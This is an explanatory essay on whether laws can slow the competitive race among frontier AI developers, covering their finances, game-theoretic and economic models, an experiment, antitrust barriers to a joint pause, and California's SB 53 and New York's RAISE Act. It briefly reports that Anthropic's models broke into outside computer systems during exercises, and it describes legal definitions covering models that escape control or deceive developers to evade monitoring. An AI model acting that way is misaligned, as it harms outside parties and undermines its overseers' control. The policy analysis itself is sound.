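# Can regulation change how AI companies behave when their commercial incentives favour racing?

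## What is the AI race, and what would it mean for a law to change a company's conduct?

The AI race is the competition among a few companies to build and sell the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies that train the most capable systems are called frontier developers. At the end of 2026 the leading American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and the rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI. Chinese companies are not far behind. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are about four months behind proprietary ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

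An AI company is racing, in the sense that matters for regulation, when it develops or releases AI faster than it would if it were sure that its rivals would hold back too. A company with no rivals might release a new model every two months because customers pay for it, but it would not be racing. The worry is that racing companies will do less safety work to save time.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, reading one another's reasons and revising their ratings as they went. Competitive pressure that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. The panel put the chance of this pressure causing a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses) by late 2030 at 16.6%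 if governments and companies added no new precautions, and below 10% with "pragmatic mitigations" in place. These estimates are beliefs, not measured frequencies, and the mitigations need not all be laws, but the panel evidently thought that deliberate measures could reduce the risk.

### What speed brings

Anthropic's finances are the clearest because it had to disclose them when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue for July to September was 17 billion dollars, up from 11.6 billion in the previous quarter and 1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in about 10 billion dollars in the same three months, nearly three times its figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies have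 counted revenue differently. Both had operating losses, of 567 million dollars at Anthropic and 10.9 billion at OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Investors still pay for the growth. They valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

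More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Leads also don't last long. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic on some measures earlier in 2026, then recovered with new models and steep price cuts, while Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%.

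AI companies also compete for staff. Anthropic employed about 5,300 people at the end of September and earned more than $6.6 million per employee over the preceding year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A business with that ratio depends heavily on a few thousand people, many of whom hold shares or options whose value moves with the company's standing. Researchers who think the best work is happening elsewhere can leave to join it.

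Finally, speed brings influence over the technology itself, which a company may want for reasons that have little to do with profit. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "a rare opportunity to shape it for the better" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A founder who fears what a careless rival would do with the most powerful system has a motive to build it first, and a fine does not directly weaken that motive.

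### Why spending commitments make it costly to slow down

Frontier developers must order computing power long before they know how much they will need. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about 895 billion dollars of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. About 70 billion dollars of it is due within twelve months (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026), roughly a year's revenue at the same rate.

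Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft largely regardless of how much computing capacity it uses, while about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use (*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, The Indian Express, 2026). If those customers switch to a rival's better model, Anthropic loses their payments but still owes the minimums. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default (*Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, NDTV Profit).

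Anthropic still has some room to delay. Some of the contracts can be cancelled, including the SpaceX deal, worth up to 120.5 billion dollars, which either party can end with 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. Anthropic also held about 132 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A delay of a few weeks would not ruin the company, and it has postponed the start of training for one advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft.

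A long slowdown while rivals carried on is a different matter. Customers move to the newest model when there is one, so the 80% figure does not imply that most of the revenue would vanish if new models stopped coming. If no company released anything better, most customers would probably keep paying for what they had. So the cost of pausing depends a great deal on whether rivals also pause, which is the case for a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once. But under a common rule Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing it ordered expecting rapid growth, and a shared slowdown could hold back that growth too. Even a developer that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would therefore have reason to prefer that it happen gradually or later.

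Shareholders also add some pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted in June that if OpenAI released a stronger model, analysts might mark Anthropic down as slow and too safe, even where its caution was right. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes, so investors cannot outvote them on ordinary matters, but investors can sell their shares.

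### Four things a law could change

Suppose a legislature bars developers from releasing a model until they have tested whether it can help an intruder shut down a power grid and have published a summary of the results. If a developer called Larkfield obeys, what has changed?

The law may change only what Larkfield publishes. The company was already running a few such tests, so a lawyer writes them up in twenty pages and nothing else changes. If the legislature hoped for more, this is paper compliance, meaning that Larkfield has met the formal demand without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. Publication can still do some good, since customers, journalists and courts can use what they read. US securities law has already made Anthropic disclose a good deal. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counts 94 pages describing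 risks in the company's 335-page October filing, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet Anthropic disclosed these risks alongside its plan for continuous releases, and Wang and Soni, who read an earlier draft, noted that it did not disclose what it spends on safety research.

The rule might go further and change Larkfield's procedures. The company could hire people to attack its own model, pay an outside laboratory to repeat the tests, restrict access to the files that contain the model and set up a channel for reporting accidents. These steps cost money but don't necessarily slow the company down. They are also hard to verify from outside, because a careless test can produce much the same summary as a thorough one. Checking them takes inspectors or staff who are willing to talk.

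The rule can also change when Larkfield releases its model. If the tests show that the model can find its way into a grid's control system, and Larkfield holds it back for ten weeks to fix the fault, the company loses time in the race. People who ask whether regulation can slow the race usually have this kind of change in mind, and a release date is at least public. But Larkfield might also be ten weeks late because its lawyers were slow with the summary, in which case the delay has not improved safety. The rule also covers only release, so Larkfield could spend the ten weeks training the next model and using the unreleased one inside the company.

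The deepest change would be in Larkfield's aims. Its managers would become unwilling to sell a tool that can black out a city, whether or not anyone was checking. As evidence, they would start testing for attacks on water systems, which the legislature forgot to mention, and would keep testing after the law was repealed. A form can't show a company's aims, and a company has no single mind to hold them. Its aims consist of what its charter commits it to, what the people in control want, and what it pays its staff to achieve.

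Company law has some influence over the charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. But stating an aim in a charter does not ensure that the company holds it, and the duty to balance does not settle how much weight each interest gets. The trust's power is also limited, because the founders and employees can together overrule it, according to the commentator thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

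### The missing comparison

If Larkfield releases its model ten weeks late, the rule may have caused the delay, or a shipment of chips may have been late. To know whether the rule worked, one would have to know when Larkfield would have released the model without it, and nobody can observe that.

A real delay at Anthropic shows how easily a law could get credit for a change it didn't cause. The company postponed a training run to improve security, and separately suspended certain cybersecurity tests after its models broke into outside computer systems during exercises. The Indian Express attributed these decisions to the company's security concerns and the incidents, and mentioned no law requiring them. If a security law had come into force that month, its sponsors could have held up both decisions as proof that it worked. Critics could make the opposite mistake by calling a law useless because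 releases sped up in the year after it passed, when they might have sped up even more without it.

Markets also produce some of what regulators want. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that companies competing to sell better coding assistants may make AI more controllable even if safety is not their motive. Regulation could then get credit for a change that customers had demanded. Bryan and Teodoridis do not think the market can be left to itself, because a company that gains from being first and does not pay for the harm will race regardless of the risk. They argue that rules are only one of the forces acting on a developer, which makes the effect of a rule hard to isolate.

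Medical researchers can test whether a treatment works by comparing patients who receive it with a control group. The same comparison is hard to make for an AI law because there are few developers, they sell the same models in many countries, and a common rule is meant to bind all of them at once. The more of the industry a law covers, the fewer unaffected companies remain for comparison.

Other evidence can partly show whether a law changed a company's conduct. One can look at what the company had planned or promised before the law, whether its conduct shifts around the deadline, and whether it treats what the law requires differently from similar things the law leaves out. If Larkfield had never tested for attacks on power grids, began in the month the rule took effect, and still does not test for attacks on water systems, which the rule does not cover, then the rule very probably made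 the difference. If it had been testing for both since long before, the rule probably changed only what it reports, by adding a summary.

### Are the companies committed to racing?

Frontier developers' own statements do not fit neatly with the common assumption that they are determined to race. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, he promised the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as safety required and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own, beyond allowing in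 outside evaluators.

One can read the ten days as hypocrisy, but they are also what one would expect from a company that would accept a limit on everybody but not on itself alone. Such a company also has selfish reasons to want rules for its rivals. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

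OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate committee in 2023 for a licensing system for powerful models. In 2024 the company opposed a California safety bill, and it has since changed its position on the state's rules. A company that praises regulation but opposes a particular bill may honestly think the bill is badly drafted, or it may praise regulation only because doing so commits it to nothing. Its general statements don't distinguish the two, so better evidence is how it responds to a specific proposal that would bind its rivals and also burden the company itself.

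## Why do companies race even when they fear the risks?

Two companies can both prefer a slower pace and still race, because neither controls what the other does. Game theorists study such problems with small tables of choices and payoffs. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the previous section, has one rival, Denholm. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to be cautious (test thoroughly and release late) or to race. The payoffs are in arbitrary units and already include whatever the managers fear from an accident. If both are cautious, each earns 3. If only one races, it takes customers from its rival and earns 4, while the rival earns 1. If both race, neither gets ahead, both run more risk, and each earns 2.

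| Larkfield's payoff, then Denholm's | Denholm is cautious | Denholm races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Larkfield races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Denholm holds back, Larkfield earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Denholm races, Larkfield earns 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing earns Larkfield 1 more either way, so it is Larkfield's dominant strategy. Denholm faces the same payoffs, so both companies race and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because a company that believes its rival's promise to hold back still earns more by racing.

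Suppose a law always fines companies that race. With a fine of 1.5, racing earns 2.5 against a cautious rival and 0.5 against a racing one, while caution still earns 3 and 1. Caution is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so each company earns 3, up from 2 without the law. Any certain fine above 1 has this effect. With a fine of 0.5, racing still earns more than caution (3.5 against 3, or 1.5 against 1), so both companies keep racing and earn less than before. A large fine can be just as weak if regulators seldom impose it. A fine of 5 with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed has an expected penalty (its size multiplied by its probability) of 0.5.

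The answer changes if the companies fear the risks a little more. Suppose each company earns 4 when both are cautious and a lone racer earns only 3, perhaps because its managers think a rushed release could cause an accident that costs more than the extra customers bring in. Larkfield then does best by matching Denholm. It earns 4 rather than 3 by being cautious when Denholm is cautious, and 2 rather than 1 by racing when Denholm races. The companies could settle into both being cautious or both racing, and neither would then want to switch on its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

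In the assurance game, Larkfield should be cautious if it thinks the chance that Denholm will be cautious is above one half. Inspections that let each company see the other holding back might therefore be enough without a fine. The fine of 0.5 that had no effect in the prisoner's dilemma also helps here, because it lowers Larkfield's threshold from one half to one quarter.

Much therefore depends on whether frontier developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a 2026 statement in which Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Taken at face value, the statement fits an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma has the same reason to make this offer, since it also gains if everyone slows down, and it gives up nothing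 by offering until someone builds a way to verify a pause.

### Putting numbers on the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early formal model of an AI race, shows how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be safe. From 2020, Han and colleagues developed evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread through a population. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), this work examined how incentives and regulation change the amount of unsafe development. In a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies race forever if the risk of disaster is low and don't race if it is high, which resembles the difference between the two games above. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

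These models mostly show the direction in which competition pushes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to show how far it pushes. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers.

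The developers compete for a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half of the industry's value at the end of the period. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The developers also share a risk, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all three. The danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety researchers learn more, so a slower developer reaches the most dangerous stage knowing more about safety.

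Gan then asks how much a further month of delay must reduce the hazard before a developer will accept it. If the three companies decided together, they would weigh only the ordinary cost of waiting for their money, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. A company deciding alone leaves out the losses its speed could inflict on its two rivals. It therefore counts only a third of the harm, and the reduction has to be three times as large to persuade it. It also has to be paid, in effect, for the worse odds of winning the prize:

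hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. A racing developer would accept a month's delay only if it removed 33 times as much danger as the three developers would require if they acted together.

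| Who sets the pace | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer, with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

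The common rule in the last row maximises the companies' own combined value. Gan does not count the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. So three purely selfish companies would take 69 months if they could choose together, but they take 18 because they choose separately. The rule's research share of 0.06% is close to stopping, and capability still advances only because the developers' computing power doubles every six months.

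The lottery row suggests that the prize causes most of the risk, since taking speed out of the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. But the size of that effect depends on what is removed first. If developers first had to count the full harm from their own speed, with the prize still in place, the risk would fall to 33%, and the contest would explain only 39% of the gap between racing and the common rule. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Gan's average over both orders attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest.

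Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every developer published its capability findings at once, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures are based on judgment. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that companies are racing or that the danger is 75%, but it can show how much a common rule could matter if those things were true.

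The gap is smaller when the danger is lower. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the difference on average. If the risk is below about 11.8%, companies do not choose the assumed 50% share however strong the contest is, because their impatience and their disregard for harm to rivals already push them past it. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, below that threshold, but they do not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average case.

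The fit also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months. When Gan reran the short cases with the strength of the contest held at its original value, the developers raced as hard as the model allows, putting 95% of their computing power into capability research. So the problem is the assumed speed, and a short takeoff does not make the model's companies cautious.

More worryingly, the payoffs of Gan's developers leave out the revenue that customers bring in during the race. Including it could speed up the race or slow it down. Customers reward new models, which gives developers a reason to hurry, but serving customers uses chips that researchers could otherwise have.

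### Why one company's caution, or an audit, changes little

If one of Gan's three developers adopts the common rule's research share alone, its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same restraint binds all three. Either rival can still cause the catastrophe, and the two are still racing each other. If the prize were smaller, they might even speed up in response to a modest slowdown. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is".

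A pledge by all three wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by secretly speeding up again. A voluntary delay can still be useful, since holding back one faulty model may prevent an accident with that model. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). In Gan's model, developers choose a single pace for the whole period, so we can infer little from it about such pauses except that they leave rivals' incentives unchanged.

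Gan uses the same reasoning to predict that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race. Under this voluntary agreement of September 2026, six companies promised safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. Audits might make the companies do more safety work, but the accord changes none of the quantities in the hurdle formula, so each month of delay still lowers a developer's odds of winning by as much as before.

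To see how much audits could achieve, Gan made every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The risk under racing fell from 75% to 53.6%. But the developers also raised their capability research from 50% to 75%, because a month of delay removed less danger when they had more safety knowledge. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, this shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16. Combining the 25% safety share with a common rule on speed gives a risk of 4.1%, against 5.8% for the rule alone.

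The offset is probably too strong. Spending 25% on safety and 75% on capability leaves nothing for customers, and only a company whose customers don't matter, like Gan's, would do that. The prediction also applies only to audits that don't affect release dates. An auditor who could stop a release would limit speed, but making the accord's audits law would not by itself give auditors that power.

### A safety rule that lowers safety

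In Gan's model, developers offset part of a safety requirement by going faster. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which companies offset more than all of it. The paper's model does not include a race. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, such as a company selling software to hospitals, adapts it. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share revenue that rises with the product's safety and performance.

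In the simplest example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without any law, the developer raises safety to 0.25 on an arbitrary scale and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Now suppose a law requires the finished product to reach 0.4 and holds only the specialist responsible. The developer then stops spending on safety, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. It loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist, starting from zero, does only what the law requires, so the product ends up at 0.4, less safe than it would be without the law. A floor of 0.6 would have raised safety.

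Laufer and colleagues prove that in a wide class of such games, some weak rule on specialists backfires. These games have a standard form of costs, and the market already produces some safety and some performance. The effect never appears when the law binds only the developer. When floors of the right strength bind both companies, safety can rise and both can earn more, because each can invest without worrying that the other will free-ride on its effort. The sure fine did the same for Larkfield and Denholm. The result assumes that penalties are strict enough to make companies comply, so the backfiring comes from which companies the rule binds and how high it is set, not from evasion.

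### What people did when they played the race

All these results assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han tested a race on real people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, giving 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent played Unsafe. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

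A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk.

With a maximum of 60%, the experiment resembles the assurance game. The paper's formulas imply that two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, a lone Unsafe player about 49, and two Unsafe players about 27 each. At 90%, a lone Unsafe player can expect only 12. A player who was confident of a Safe opponent should therefore have played Safe in both the 60% and 90% groups. But at 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so players have little reason to choose Safe.

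Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time with the 10% maximum and 56% with either the 60% or the 90% maximum. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, and its difference from the other two is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

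They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was imitation. In one of their regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, being ahead was associated with less Unsafe play, but the effect was significant in one version of the analysis and not in another, and in a simpler version it was in the opposite direction. They found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

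Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure rather than target only individual risk. Their experiment can't establish this, because every pair competed under the same rules and only the setback risk varied. It does suggest that raising an already heavy threat may add little when the threat falls only on the winner, since a player who expects to lose has nothing to fear from it. The participants also played for a few pounds over about ten rounds and had no way to make an agreement. Company executives do have a way, though using it may be illegal.

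### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a joint pause could fall into this group, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

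A court that did listen might still refuse to accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials decline to.

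The conflict worsens as the design of a pause improves. The researchers Alaga and Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, the others stop work on similar models, and all resume once the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but no company can count on the others to stop. Binding commitments, notification, checks and consequences for cheating would give companies the confidence that the assurance game requires, but would also give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement.

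On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all other paid subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint centres on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

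Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements. Public support for an idea is not obviously an agreement to carry it out, and Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. But the case shows that even talking about a common pace is risky. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, which is the kind of restraint that achieves least in Gan's model.

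Amodei had foreseen the problem. In the essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Those talks appear to have been about safety measures, not a general slowdown, so Anthropic and OpenAI could both be right about the conversations they had in mind.

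Officials have mostly been unsympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the big developers would be keeping competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks. It adds that guidance from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks but does not necessarily settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

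Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, from PYMNTS, reports that some smaller technology companies have questioned whether an exemption would strengthen the largest ones. Antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One of them, citing the engineers' case, thought that agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety at all. That objection is a problem for anyone who hopes guidance will be enough, because a slowdown would give up some competition for the sake of safety.

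Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let developers share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. According to Asianet Newsable, the exemption has gone into an annual defence bill. Sharing warnings could improve each company's precautions, but it would not stop a rival from racing.

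Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that makes developers stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with one another, so a statute would largely remove the antitrust problem. Even the chatbot users who are suing say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a statute was coming. By September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing advanced models. These measures are closer to the audits in Gan's model than to a limit on speed.

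## What do the current rules require?

American and European law both now impose duties on frontier AI developers, but neither limits how fast a company may develop AI. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House, the first of which are due on 31 December 2026.

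### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliated companies' revenue, so a laboratory with few sales of its own can still count as large if its group's combined revenue is above the threshold.

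SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Larkfield's imaginary law was about a model that helps an intruder shut down a power grid. If the intruder directed the model throughout, SB 53 would probably not treat the attack as a catastrophic risk, however many people it harmed.

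A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to each of ten subjects. These include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the precautions the developer would then take, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't set the danger thresholds, prescribe the tests or define how much risk is too much.

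The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller frontier developers have to provide little more than a product description, with the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The "system card" that developers commonly publish with a new model meets the requirement if it contains this information. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 therefore mostly turned an existing practice into a legal duty. It also banned materially misleading statements to the public about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

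Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

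Few incidents qualify as critical under SB 53. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law probably didn't require a report when Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems during exercises in 2026, unless somebody was hurt.

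The law's protection of whistleblowers may matter more than the reports it requires, because outsiders can't easily tell a careless safety test from a thorough one. A developer may not punish safety staff for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If a fired employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the firing, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

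SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stronger than California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the ban on dangerous releases with a text close to SB 53. It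 has the same thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and almost the same framework, though New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

New York's law differs from California's mostly in supervision. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

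New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, even in part. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It contains nothing about the model's safety, so the office could hardly use it to keep a dangerous model out. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

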